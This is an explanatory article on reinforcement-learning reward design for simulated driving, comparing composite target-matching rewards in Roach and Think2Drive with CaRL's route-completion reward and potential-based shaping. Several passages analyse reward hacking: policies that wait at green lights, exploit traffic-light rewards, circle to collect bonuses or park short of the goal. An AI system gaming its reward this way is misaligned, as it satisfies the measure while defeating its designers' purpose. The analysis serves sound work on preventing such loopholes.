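# Simple versus composite rewards in large-scale driving self-play

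## What is a driving reward, and in what sense can it be simple?

A driving policy is a function that turns what a vehicle observes into a driving action, such as braking or steering slightly left. In current research the function is usually a neural network, and one way to train it is reinforcement learning. The network drives in a simulator and receives a number, called the reward, after every action. Training adjusts the network to collect a larger total reward. Researchers write the reward formula by hand, and in pure reinforcement learning the network gets no other guidance about what good driving is.

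Driving rewards are broadly either composite or simple. A composite reward sums several weighted terms, such as speed, lane position, heading and comfort. A simple reward has one main source, such as progress along the route, plus consequences for infractions (collisions, red lights and other driving faults). Which style works better in very large-scale training is an open question, partly because "simple" has at least four meanings in this literature.

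### One car on one route

For example, a car might have to drive one kilometre through a simulated town, with a turn and a traffic light on the way. Ten times a second, the policy receives a description of the surroundings and picks an action, the simulator moves everything forward by a tenth of a second, and the formula yields a reward. At 18 km/h the drive takes 200 seconds, so this loop runs 2,000 times. An episode is one such drive, which ends when the car reaches its destination or something cuts the drive short.

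Training maximises the return, which is the discounted sum of all the rewards still to come:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) set it to 0.99 for the planner of the same name. A reward ten seconds, or 100 steps, ahead then counts for $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, of its undiscounted value, and a reward at the far end of the kilometre counts for almost nothing. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) used 0.999 and longer steps of 0.3 seconds, so a reward at the same destination, 200 seconds away, keeps about half its value.

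This arithmetic limits which rewards can work. Suppose the car earns 1 for arriving and nothing before. With a discount factor of 0.99, that reward is worth nearly zero at the start of a 2,000-step route, and an untrained policy would hardly ever arrive by chance. In a nine-second scene of 90 steps, the same reward keeps 40% of its value. On long routes, designers can reward each bit of progress as it happens. They can also add shaping terms, which guide learning without stating the aim, such as a bonus for matching a target speed. These more frequent rewards make credit assignment easier, which means working out which of the 2,000 actions helped or hurt.

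Most systems in this field learn with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The current policy drives for a while in many copies of the simulator, and a second network, the critic, estimates the return to expect from each situation. PPO makes actions more likely if they turned out better than the estimate and less likely if they turned out worse, while a clipping rule limits how far the policy can change before PPO collects new driving data. PPO splits the collected samples into mini-batches and updates the network once per mini-batch, averaging over its samples. In a standard setting from Atari games, eight simulators supply 128 steps each, for a total of 1,024 samples. PPO divides these into four mini-batches of 256, goes through all four mini-batches four times, and then discards the data.

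Larger mini-batches let training spread over more machines, because more simulators running in parallel can contribute to the same update. Jaeger and colleagues ended up with 128 simulators and mini-batches of 16,384. GIGAFLOW, the simulator that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues built at Apple, supplies 256,000 samples per update.

In the setups described so far, the other vehicles follow hand-written rules or replay the recorded movements of human drivers. In self-play, every car runs the same network, with its own destination and its own reward, and the network is updated on the experience of all of them. *TerraZero* (2026) describes this as an automatic curriculum, because the traffic gets more competent as the policy does and nobody has to design harder lessons. The analogy with chess or Go is limited. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues,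 2025) points out that most successes of self-play came in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, and that driving is probably not like that.

Self-play also makes training scale harder to compare. A GIGAFLOW world holds up to 150 agents, and each yields a sample at every time step, so the trillion samples of a full GIGAFLOW run and the 300 million of CaRL's run in the CARLA simulator are not counts of the same thing. Jaeger and colleagues consider it unclear whether a sample from one of many agents is worth as much as a separate time step.

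### Simulators and scores

CARLA is an open-source 3D simulator with synthetic towns. Its test routes take minutes to drive and contain staged hazards, such as a pedestrian who darts into the road. Route completion (RC) is the percentage of the route the car has driven, and the Driving Score (DS) is RC multiplied by a factor that falls with each infraction. A car that covers 80% of its route and commits two infractions, each with a factor of 0.65, gets 80 × 0.65 × 0.65, or about 34. Because the penalties multiply, scores can become very low on long routes. Jaeger and colleagues simulated a hypothetical driver that always finishes and handles 84% of hazards correctly. On routes with 90 hazards, it averaged a DS of 0.6 out of 100.

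Scores from different versions of a CARLA benchmark are not comparable, so CaRL's 64 DS and GIGAFLOW's 92 don't show which policy is better, let alone which reward. CaRL's score comes from longest6 v2, a set of 36 routes on which background traffic drives at up to 80 km/h. GIGAFLOW's comes from the older longest6, where traffic was two to three times slower.

The second simulator, nuPlan, starts from recordings of real traffic in four cities and simulates 15 seconds at a time. The other vehicles either replay the recording or follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule that accelerates towards a desired speed unless something is in the way. The closed-loop score (CLS) runs from 0 to 100. It is a weighted average of progress, time-to-collision, speed compliance and comfort, in the ratio 5:5:4:2, multiplied by penalties for major faults such as causing a collision. ("Closed-loop" means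 that the planner's actions change what happens next.)

On Val14, the usual set of 1,118 nuPlan scenes, the human drivers' own recorded paths score 93.5 when the other traffic also replays its recording, which leaves little room to score higher. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* that lane-following plus a collision check largely solves Val14, and a rule-based planner of that type scores 92. A high CLS is therefore weak evidence that a policy can negotiate with other drivers.

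The Waymo Open Motion Dataset contains more than 100,000 recorded traffic scenes, each about nine seconds long, and Waymax is a fast simulator for driving in them. Waymax measures collisions, departures from the road and progress separately and does not combine them into an overall score, so Cusumano-Towner and colleagues devised one for their headline result. GPUDrive, an academic simulator for training many agents at once, uses the same recordings and sets each agent's goal to the last recorded position of the vehicle it replaces.

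Researchers call the planners from these projects privileged because they receive the true positions of other road users from the simulator instead of working from camera images. CaRL's input is an image drawn by software from the simulator's data. It shows a map from above, with vehicles as boxes whose brightness encodes their speed. A GIGAFLOW agent instead receives lists of numbers, which during training include the positions, sizes and velocities of up to 20 nearby road users, but never their goals. Collisions in these experiments therefore result mostly from poor decisions rather than errors in perception. This makes the effect of the reward easier to isolate, but it also means that the scores don't measure driving with real sensors. Research is moving in that direction. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) applies self-play to end-to-end driving, in which a single network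 handles everything from sensing to action.

### Four meanings of "simple"

In the plainest sense, a driving reward is simple if its formula has few terms. The default reward in *GPUDrive* (Kazemkhani, Pandya and colleagues, 2024) is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Cornelisse and colleagues, who scaled up training in the same simulator, added penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. GIGAFLOW calls its reward minimalistic, though it has ten terms. CaRL rewards only route completion, but five kinds of lesser fault reduce that reward and six kinds of major fault end the episode. If we count conditions instead of sources of reward, CaRL's formula is about as long as GIGAFLOW's.

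A reward can also be simple in the way its parts combine. In a sum, a gain in one term can make up for a loss in another. A car that stands still in the middle of its lane earns nothing for speed, but it may still collect reward for position and heading. In a product, a single factor of zero makes the whole reward for that moment zero. Ending the episode has a similar effect, because the car loses whatever reward the rest of the route would have brought. CaRL uses both multiplication and termination, and its only subtraction is 1 point, out of the 100 available on a route, for a collision or running a red light. GPUDrive and GIGAFLOW add their terms, as does Roach (Zhang et al., 2021), the most popular reinforcement-learning planner for CARLA. The benchmark scores also differ in this way, since DS is a pure product and CLS is a product in which one factor is a sum.

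Rewards also differ in whether they specify what to achieve or how to drive. Roach's terms compare the car's speed, position and heading with desired values that hand-written rules compute at every step, so the car earns most by doing what the rules would do, even where the rules are poor. A reward for reaching a goal without a crash does not specify how to drive. Jaeger and colleagues adopt "what, not how" as a principle and use no rule-based planner, but they do not follow the principle strictly. One of their factors falls as the car strays from the centre of its lane, because without it the policy ignored lanes. GIGAFLOW has no desired trajectory either, but its reward has terms for lane alignment, lane centring and reversing.

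Finally, a reward may be simple because its weights are fixed and need no tuning. The weights in a sum determine, for example, how much discomfort is worth one avoided collision, and someone has to find values that produce sensible driving. Cornelisse and colleagues fixed theirs at 1.0 for the goal and 0.75 for each penalty. Distelzweig and colleagues, who use the same three kinds of term, report that such a reward requires almost no tuning. CaRL has no weights to balance between sources of reward, although its designers still had to choose thresholds and penalty strengths. GIGAFLOW uses reward conditioning, in which each agent draws most of its weights at random at the start of an episode and receives them as an input, so that one network learns many driving styles. The designer doesn't have to find the right weights before training, but must still choose the ranges and, after training,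 find weights that make the network drive well.

| System | Few terms | Multiplies or ends the episode, does not add | What, not how | Fixed weights, no tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roach | No | No | No | Fixed, but tuned |
| CaRL | One source, eleven conditions | Yes, apart from a small final penalty | Mostly | Mostly; thresholds remain |
| GPUDrive (2025 training) | Yes, three | No | Yes | Nearly |
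| GIGAFLOW | No, ten | No | Partly | No; random in training, chosen afterwards |

GPUDrive and CaRL are both known as "simple reward" systems, but GPUDrive adds its reward terms while CaRL multiplies them. This difference matters most to the argument for CaRL, so a result for one system does not necessarily apply to the other.

### From speed to sums, and the claim against sums

Jaeger and colleagues describe a shift from simple rewards to composite ones. Early work, such as a 2019 project by Kendall and colleagues, dealt with lane keeping on an empty street and could reward forward speed until an infraction ended the episode. Similar rewards worked in racing and indoor navigation as long as nothing else moved. Several groups then reported that these rewards failed once other road users were present, apparently because they gave the learner too little feedback. In 2020 Toromanoff and colleagues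 trained a policy from scratch in CARLA's reactive traffic by rewarding closeness to a desired position, heading and speed. Composite rewards of this kind became standard in CARLA, including in Roach and later Think2Drive (2024). Jaeger and colleagues want to reverse this trend, but the sequence of designs does not depend on their opinion of it.

They claim that earlier researchers did not need to abandon simple rewards. They report that PPO fails to optimise the Roach reward when the mini-batch grows, whereas a reward built on route completion does better with larger mini-batches. If that holds generally, composite rewards rule out the most convenient way to train on much more data, and the simple rewards may only have needed larger mini-batches.

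The experiment behind this claim did not use self-play. CaRL, like Roach and Think2Drive, learns as a single car among vehicles that follow rules, scripts or recordings. The experiment is well controlled because Jaeger and colleagues trained with both rewards at both mini-batch sizes in the same simulator. No self-play study has yet published a test with this design.

The self-play evidence comes from Nocturne (an earlier simulator built on recorded traffic), GPUDrive, GIGAFLOW and their successors. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) followed the GIGAFLOW approach on the map of a real city. Their results fell short of the original's on CARLA and Waymax, in part because of reward hacking at traffic lights, where the policy earned reward in a way that defeated the designers' purpose. Distelzweig and colleagues come closest to directly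 comparing simple and composite rewards. They trained one policy with three kinds of reward term (goal, collision, leaving the road) and another with added terms for behaviour such as comfort and lane alignment, each for 100 billion agent steps. Both policies learned to avoid collisions with traffic like themselves. Both did much worse among IDM vehicles, and the policy with the added terms got somewhat worse than the other did.

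Neither of those policies got stuck standing still, and GIGAFLOW successfully trained a policy with a ten-term sum and updates of 256,000 samples. Sums therefore don't always break down at scale, so the claim against composite rewards must be about particular terms or the conditions under which the policy learns.

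## How do the composite rewards of CARLA planners work, and what do they teach by mistake?

Roach and Think2Drive reward the car for staying close to targets that hand-written rules compute. Their formulas show why this makes driving easier to learn but also rewards some bad driving.

### Rewarding closeness to a target

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde introduced the design in *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances* (2019, published at a conference in 2020). They trained a policy that drove using a single front camera and won the camera-only track of a CARLA competition. Their speed term is 1 when the car drives at the desired speed and falls linearly towards 0 as the car goes faster or slower. The desired speed is normally 40 km/h. It falls to zero as the car approaches a red light, a vehicle or a pedestrian, and rises again when the way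 is clear. The position term is 0 in the middle of the lane and −1 at the lane's edge, two metres away.

With those two terms alone, the car wove from side to side, because weaving near the centre earned almost as much reward as driving straight. So Toromanoff and colleagues added a third term, which falls as the angle between the car and its lane grows. The episode ends with a reward of −1 if the car leaves its lane, hits something, runs a red light or stops for no reason.

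Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach*, adopted the design for Roach. The name is short for "RL coach", since they wanted a planner whose decisions could serve as training examples for camera-based networks. Roach's full reward is

$$r = \left(1 - \frac{|s - s_{\text{desired}}|}{6}\right) - 0.5\,\Delta_p - \Delta_r - 0.1\,c + r_{\text{terminal}}$$

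Here $s$ is the car's speed in metres per second, $\Delta_p$ is its distance in metres from the centre line of the route, and $\Delta_r$ is the angle in radians between its heading and the route's. The value of $c$ is 1 if the steering, on a scale from −1 to 1, has changed by more than 0.01 since the previous step, and 0 otherwise. The terminal term is 0 until the episode ends. It is −1 if the episode ends because the car has strayed more than 3.5 metres from the route or has stayed below 0.1 m/s for more than 90 seconds. It is $-1 - s$ if the car collides with something or runs a red light or stop sign, so a crash at 6 m/s gives a terminal term of −7.

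The desired speed is 6 m/s (about 22 km/h) on a clear road, and it falls linearly to 0 as the car nears an obstacle. Zhang and colleagues found obstacles with the hazard detector from CARLA's Autopilot, a simple rule-based driver. The detector treats vehicles, pedestrians, red lights and stop signs ahead as hazards.

Only the speed term can be positive. A car that follows its lane perfectly at 6 m/s on a clear road earns 1 per step, and so does a car that waits in the middle of its lane at a red light. No term depends on the distance covered. The car gets no bonus for arriving, because the simulator picks a new destination whenever the car reaches the old one.

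On a clear road, a stationary car in the right position earns 0 per step, and a clumsy moving car can earn less. For example, a car moving at 3 m/s earns 0.5 for speed but loses 0.5 for being one metre off centre, 0.2 for pointing 0.2 radians (11 degrees) away from the route and 0.1 for steering jerkily, a total of −0.3 per step.

The reward in Think2Drive adds a term for distance. Li, Jia and colleagues, in *Think2Drive*, trained their planner inside a world model, which is a neural network that predicts how the traffic and the reward will respond to each action. Their reward has four parts, for speed, distance travelled, deviation from the lane centre and changes in steering, but the paper does not give the weights. Jaeger and colleagues had to fill them in when they rebuilt the planner as a baseline for CaRL:

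$$r = r_{\text{speed}} + r_{\text{travel}} + 2\,p_{\text{deviation}} + 0.5\,c_{\text{steer}}$$

In this version the speed reward is $1 - |v - v_{\text{target}}|/7.5$ and the travel reward is the distance driven in metres. The deviation penalty is $-d/8$, where $d$ is the distance from the route in metres. The steering penalty grows with the change in steering since the last step. Li and colleagues included it because Roach's heading wavered even on straight roads, despite Roach's own penalty on steering changes.

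The target speed is 80% of the speed limit unless a vehicle, a red light or a stop sign ahead calls for a lower one:

$$v_{\text{target}} = 0.8\,v_{\text{limit}} \cdot \frac{\text{clip}(d - m,\ 0,\ 12.5)}{12.5}$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the object in metres, and $m$ is a safety margin of 8 metres for vehicles, 4 for traffic lights and 2.5 for stop signs. The clip function keeps its value between 0 and 12.5. If the speed limit is 50 km/h, the target speed is 40 km/h on a clear road, 20 km/h when a vehicle is 14.25 metres ahead, and zero when it is within 8 metres. The terminal rewards resemble Roach's, with an extra +1 for finishing the route.

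The travel term makes waiting less attractive relative to driving, because a car stopped at a red light earns only the speed reward. At 10 m/s a car covers one metre in a tenth of a second, so it earns as much for moving as for matching the target speed exactly.

### What frequent feedback makes easier

The argument for these targets is that they make credit assignment easier. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian because it failed to brake two seconds earlier. If the only feedback is a penalty at the moment of impact, the learning algorithm has to determine which of the last 20 or more actions was the mistake. A desired-speed target gives each of those actions a lower reward than braking would have earned. The reward is also lower when the car fails to brake but doesn't hit anyone, so the policy can learn to brake without a crash.

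Toromanoff and colleagues tested how much this helps by fixing the desired speed at a constant value, so the policy had to learn to brake only from the −1 and the end of the episode. After 20 million steps, or about 20 days of simulated driving, it passed 31% of traffic lights legally and avoided 42% of the pedestrians who crossed its path. Policies trained with the full reward passed about 98% of lights legally and avoided 82–85% of pedestrians. Lights in these tests were green a quarter of the time, so 31% is close to what a car that ignored them would score.

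This is good evidence that a varying speed target helps, but weaker evidence that a simple reward could not have worked. The altered reward still rewarded driving at a constant speed, even towards a red light, so braking immediately reduced the car's reward. Braking was still better over the long run, because running the light ended the episode, but the speed term made that harder to discover. Toromanoff and colleagues did not try a reward with no speed target. They also used a value-based algorithm, which learns an estimate of the return for each possible action, whereas Roach and CaRL use PPO. Jaeger and colleagues suspect that value-based algorithms would struggle more with a reward that gives few local hints, though they have not tested this.

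### Waiting at green lights

When Jaeger and colleagues retrained Roach on a newer version of the CARLA benchmark, it sometimes learned to stop at red lights and stay stopped after they turned green. Their example is from early in training, after about 2 million samples. Lights in CARLA are often red for a long time and green only briefly. While the light is red, the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car gets the full speed reward at no risk. If the car stays stopped when the light turns green, it loses that reward only for the short time until the light is red again.

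In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) suggest checking for loopholes of this kind by comparing the estimated return of a drive that includes the bad behaviour with that of the same drive without it. The example below applies this check to a simplified version of the problem, with invented timings. The car earns 1 per step when its speed matches the target and 0 otherwise. There are ten steps a second and the discount factor is 0.99. The light is green for 2 seconds (20 steps) and red for 18 seconds (180 steps).

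A car that waits indefinitely, starting at the beginning of a green phase, earns nothing for 20 steps, then 1 per step for 180 steps, and so on. Its return is

$$V_{\text{wait}} = \frac{\gamma^{20} - \gamma^{200}}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^{200})} \approx \frac{0.818 - 0.134}{0.01 \times 0.866} \approx 79$$

A car that drives on and always matches its target earns 1 on every step, for a return of 100. But suppose it also has a probability $p$ of crashing at each step, and that a crash ends the episode. Its return is then

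$$V_{\text{drive}} = \frac{1}{1 - \gamma(1-p)}$$

With a 1% risk per step, or one crash every 10 seconds on average, this is only about 50, so waiting earns more. Driving earns more once the risk falls below about 0.27% per step, or one crash every 37 seconds. A policy may well crash more often than that at the start of training, in which case it earns more by waiting. As it gets better at avoiding collisions, driving starts to earn more. This is consistent with what Jaeger and colleagues saw in many of their training runs, where the policy eventually stopped waiting at green lights.

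A larger crash penalty would make this problem worse, because it lowers the value of driving but not of waiting. Roach's 90-second limit on standing still does little to help. When the car first stops, the limit is 900 steps away, and at a discount factor of 0.99 a reward that far ahead keeps about 0.01% of its value. Zhang and colleagues also added a training aid outside the reward. When an episode ends because the car was blocked, this aid nudges the policy towards accelerating in the situations from the last ten seconds. This may help a policy escape, but it doesn't change which behaviour earns more reward.

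A travel reward does change that. At 6 m/s the car covers 0.6 metres per step, so a term like Think2Drive's would raise the reward for driving from 1 to 1.6 per step. The driver with a 1% crash risk would then have a return of about 80, roughly the same as for waiting.

Even so, Li and colleagues report that their planner could get stuck in over-cautious driving. They blame the mix of traffic situations, not the reward. Keeping a safe distance is easy to learn and works when the car in front brakes suddenly, but it fails when the planner has to merge into fast traffic. To fix this, they added a warm-up stage with only simple lane following and turns, and they reset all the planner's weights partway through training. In their ablation, removing either of these hurt performance more than removing any other component they tested. One reason the warm-up may help, judging from the waiting example,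 is that a policy that already drives with few crashes has less to gain from standing still.

Some of the problem at green lights remained after Roach's training converged. In one example, a fully trained policy approaches a green light at 4 m/s, slows to 3 m/s just before it and speeds up to 5 m/s afterwards. Jaeger and colleagues presume that slowing down raises the chance of catching the next red phase. The slowing could also be ordinary caution, since the green phase is short and Roach's penalty for running a red light grows with speed. Their observations don't distinguish these explanations.

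### How far the rules limit the policy

When the reward's rules compute a bad target speed, Roach can earn less for driving well than for driving badly. Zhang and colleagues describe two such cases in their appendix. On multi-lane roads, the hazard detector also reacts to vehicles in neighbouring lanes, so Roach learned to slow down for them. The detector also covers a sector of only about 40 degrees and misses vehicles and pedestrians to the right, and Roach tends to collide after right turns. Zhang and colleagues recommended either a better detector or a "less artificial reward based on simulation states". The reward also falls at any speed above 6 m/s, so Roach has no incentive to keep up with faster traffic.

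Jaeger and colleagues go further and argue that such a reward limits the policy to the performance of the rule-based planner behind it. Taken literally, this doesn't fit Roach's original results. On a benchmark with dense traffic, Roach had a driving score of 96 in one town, while the Autopilot whose hazard detector it learned from had 79. Roach ran 0.16 red lights per kilometre and the Autopilot ran 1.93. On a second benchmark with longer routes, Roach's lead ranged from zero to nine points.

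A policy can probably do better than the rules because only part of its reward comes from them. The penalties for collisions and red lights depend on what actually happens, so the policy can learn to avoid infractions that the rules would have caused. The rules therefore limit how well the policy makes particular decisions, such as what to do about a car in the next lane, but they don't necessarily limit its overall score.

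Lane changes show how hard it can be to separate the effect of the reward from the rest of the set-up. Roach follows a route computed by A\*, a standard algorithm for finding short paths, and this route fixes the lane and the point of every lane change. Because the episode ends if the car gets 3.5 metres away from the planned lane, Roach cannot choose a lane to suit the traffic. If another vehicle is in the way at the planned point, the car has to stop and wait, possibly in the middle of a highway. Jaeger and colleagues found that Roach often collided with the other vehicle instead of stopping.

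Removing that constraint was not enough. When Jaeger and colleagues let their own policy leave the planned lane, it still followed the lane most of the time, apparently because it steered by the route drawn in its input image. It did not start choosing its own lanes until they limited the drawn route to intersections. Together with a wider view of the surroundings, this change reduced the policy's rate of vehicle collisions from 1.41 to 0.91. But the policy now took wrong turns, and its route completion fell from 94% to 63% in a run of 10 million samples. The input was thus partly responsible for the rigid lane changes, but the detailed route had also helped the policy take the right turns.

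### Flaws in other published rewards

Knox and colleagues looked for this kind of problem in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including the one by Toromanoff and colleagues, and judged that 13 clearly used shaping terms. Examples include rewards for staying near the lane centre, for not changing lanes and for steering straight. Each of these behaviours usually goes along with good driving, but exceptions are easy to think of. A penalty for changing lanes, for instance, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically.

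They studied ten of the papers in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers. Eight used shaping terms, and none of the eight explicitly separated them from the reward for the actual aim. There are ways to add shaping without changing which policy is best, but they require the designer to define the two parts separately. Only two groups, including Toromanoff and colleagues, acknowledged using shaping.

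All eight groups that described their design process used trial and error. They trained a policy, looked at how it drove, adjusted the reward's terms or weights, and trained again. Knox and colleagues think they found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes because the designers would have noticed them during this process. However, trial and error also fits the reward to one algorithm and one length of training, and nobody knows what driving the reward will produce under other conditions. Roach's failure with larger mini-batches may be an example.

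Knox and colleagues also compared the total reward for a car that stays parked with the total for one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They could make this comparison for nine papers, and in seven of them the car that crashed got the higher total.

Knox and colleagues then asked how often a car could crash before leaving it parked would earn more reward. Suppose, for example, that staying parked earns 0, a successful one-kilometre trip earns 10 and a trip that ends in a crash halfway earns −90. Driving then breaks even at nine successful trips per crash, or one crash every 9.5 kilometres. Under even the strictest of the nine rewards, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 would still score higher by driving than by staying parked.

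Roach was published after the first version of this review, but its reward also fails the parked-car test. If rewards are summed without discounting, as in the review, a car that drives perfectly at 6 m/s and crashes halfway along a one-kilometre route collects about 833 points before the crash and loses 7 for crashing. A car parked on a clear road gets 0 per step and then −1 when the 90 seconds run out. The reward therefore favours reckless driving over standing still on a clear road, but it can favour standing still at a traffic light, where the desired speed is zero most of the time.

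One reason to keep crash penalties low is that a policy that can't yet drive would crash often, and a heavy penalty could teach it not to move at all. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. Roach instead uses the same penalty formula throughout training. Its penalty for a crash at full speed is 7 points, which is small next to the expected return of up to 100 from driving on.

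## How does a reward built on route completion work?

In CaRL, the car earns reward only for distance covered along its route. A car that waits at a red light gets nothing, whereas Roach's reward gives it the maximum for standing still. At each time step the reward is

$$r_t = RC_t \cdot \prod_i p_{t,i} - T$$

Here $RC_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car completes during that one step. The factors $p_{t,i}$ are the soft penalties. Each equals 1 while the car respects a certain condition and drops to a lower value, possibly 0, when it doesn't. A hard penalty ends the episode, and $T$ is an extra deduction at that moment. In CARLA, Jaeger and colleagues use six hard and five soft penalties:

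| Condition | When it applies | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | The car hits any object | Ends the episode, T = 1 |
| Red light | The car enters an intersection on red | Ends the episode, T = 1 |
| Stop sign | The car passes a stop sign without first slowing to 0 m/s | Ends the episode, T = 0 |
| Off road | The car leaves the drivable area | Ends the episode, T = 0 |
| Route deviation | The car is more than 30 metres from the route | Ends the episode, T = 0 |
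| Blocked | The car has not exceeded 0.1 m/s for more than 90 seconds | Ends the episode, T = 0 |
| Outside lanes | The car is on the sidewalk or in an oncoming lane | Factor of 0 |
| Lane centre | The car is away from the centre of the nearest lane, outside intersections | Factor falls from 1 at the centre to 0 at the lane marking |
| Speeding | The car exceeds the speed limit | Factor falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it |
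| Time-to-collision | A forecast shows the car overlapping another road user within a second | Factor of 0.5 |
| Comfort | The car exceeds any of six limits on acceleration, jerk and turning | Factor falls by 1/12 per limit, to 0.5 at worst |

### One time step

Suppose the route is one kilometre long, the speed limit is 30 km/h and the car is doing 36 km/h. In a tenth of a second it covers one metre, or 0.1% of the route. It is 6 km/h too fast, so the speeding factor is 0.25. It is also 0.35 metres off centre in a lane 3.5 metres wide, which is a fifth of the way to the marking, so the lane-centre factor is 0.8. The reward for this step is

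$$0.1 \times 0.25 \times 0.8 - 0 = 0.02$$

A car that drives at 30 km/h in the middle of the lane covers less ground than the speeding car but gets a reward of 0.083. Speeding lowers the reward here because each extra km/h adds about 3% to the distance covered but takes an eighth off the factor. If the speeding car also hit something during this step, its reward would be 0.02 − 1 = −0.98 and the episode would end.

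The reward has many conditions, so it is simple only in that progress is its one source and it has no rule-based target. The formula also needs progress to work. Jaeger and colleagues discuss an earlier reward by Lu and colleagues that only penalized collisions and leaving the road. Under such a reward, the best policy in traffic that reacts to the car is to stay parked. Lu and colleagues' policy learned to drive because they also trained it to imitate human drivers.

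### How large the penalties are

Soft penalties multiply the reward for progress, so they have no effect on a stationary car. A car that brakes violently to a halt would therefore avoid most of the comfort penalty if that penalty lasted only one step. To prevent this, Jaeger and colleagues keep the comfort and time-to-collision penalties active for the next 500 steps, or 50 seconds, while the other soft penalties last one step.

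The discount factor of 0.99 determines how much each fault lowers the return. A car that drives faultlessly at 30 km/h, with most of its route still ahead, has a return of about 8.3. If it crashes, it loses all of this and a further 1 point, which lowers the return by 9.3. One time-to-collision violation halves the reward for 500 steps, which lowers the return by about 4.1, so a near miss is penalized almost half as much as a crash. Three seconds in the oncoming lane lower the return by about 2.2. The car should therefore swerve into that lane if this is the only way to avoid a crash. Jaeger and colleagues wanted this ordering, since they define soft penalties as constraints that the car may violate to avoid a hard one.

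The critic has to predict these returns, but the map image doesn't show how long a penalty will stay active. Jaeger and colleagues therefore gave the critic, but not the policy, this duration as an extra input, along with the remaining route length and the time left before the blocked rule applies. The change made no clear difference to the scores.

The penalty $T$ is small so that an untrained policy, which crashes almost as soon as it moves, doesn't learn to stay parked. On a one-kilometre route, a penalty of 1 cancels the reward for ten metres of clean driving, so a car that crashes after five metres ends with −0.5, slightly less than the 0 it would get for staying parked. With a penalty of 10, it would have to drive 100 metres to cancel the penalty. The comfort factor never falls below 0.5 for a similar reason. An untrained policy can't avoid driving jerkily, and a factor of 0 would erase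 the reward it needs to learn to drive.

### Why progress cannot be farmed

Let $C_t$ be the percentage of the route completed by step $t$. The progress in each step is the difference between two successive values, so over a whole episode the intermediate values cancel:

$$(C_1 - C_0) + (C_2 - C_1) + \dots + (C_n - C_{n-1}) = C_n - C_0 \leq 100$$

Apart from the soft penalties, the total reward depends only on how far along the route the car gets, so waiting or driving in circles adds nothing. The penalties can lower the total but never raise it, because no factor exceeds 1.

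The same cancellation is behind a well-known theorem from 1999 by Ng, Harada and Russell. It tells designers how to add a shaping term to a task's own reward without changing which policies are best. They choose a potential $\Phi$, a function that gives every state a number, such as a higher number closer to the destination. The shaping term for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is then

$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

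Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the short proof. Adding up the discounted shaping terms over $n$ steps yields

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \gamma^k \left( \gamma \Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k) \right) = \gamma^n \Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the task never ends and the potential is bounded, the term $\gamma^n \Phi(s_n)$ shrinks to zero. What remains is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Shaping therefore shifts the return of every policy by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. The theorem also has a converse. Among shaping terms that depend on the transition from one state to the next, only this form preserves the best policies without further assumptions about the environment or its reward.

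Bahrpeyma points out that some steps in a loop can still earn a positive shaping reward, but no policy can raise its return by going round the loop. Other shaping terms don't rule this out. In a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm gave a simulated cyclist extra reward for riding towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles to collect that reward repeatedly.

Bonuses for matching a target are not potential-based either, because they reward the quality of the match at every step rather than only improvement in it. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares the two kinds of reward on a walking robot.

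Suppose a designer adds 0.05 per step to CaRL's reward whenever the car is in the middle of its lane. The car is ten metres from its destination and moving at 5 m/s. If it drives on, it arrives in 20 steps and earns 0.05 for progress and 0.05 for position per step, a discounted total of 1.8. If it stops in the middle of the lane instead, it can collect the position bonus for almost 90 seconds, a discounted total of 5, and still finish the route. The best policy is therefore to park just short of the destination.

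The lane bonus would not cause this problem in potential form, because a car already in the middle of its lane would earn $\gamma\Phi - \Phi$ per step for staying there, which is slightly less than zero.

### Where CaRL departs from the theorem

The theorem applies to terms added to a separate task reward, but in CaRL progress is the task reward. If the car's only reward were progress in exact potential form, with the potential set to zero at the end of the episode, every policy would have the same return and training could not increase it.

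CaRL leaves out the $\gamma$ inside the difference, so the car earns $C_{t+1} - C_t$ and not $\gamma C_{t+1} - C_t$. This makes the timing of progress matter. For a car that starts at 0% and incurs no soft penalties, the discounted return from progress can be rearranged as

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k (C_{k+1} - C_k) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k C_{k+1}$$

where $C$ keeps its last value after the episode ends. The right-hand side is a weighted average of route completion over time, and the near future counts most. A faster car has a higher average because it gets further sooner, and a crash freezes the percentage where it stands. On a long route, halving the speed roughly halves the return. This is why Jaeger and colleagues included no bonus for arriving early.

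CaRL also treats the end of the episode differently. When an episode has a finite length, the term $\gamma^n \Phi(s_n)$ does not vanish, and it can change which policy is best. Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, explain that the known remedy, setting the potential of every final state to zero, has a drawback. If the only task reward is for reaching a goal, all failed attempts then have the same return, however close to the goal they ended. Cipollone and colleagues therefore keep the final potential. CaRL has a similar effect, since a car that crashes after 30% of its route keeps the reward it earned up to that point.

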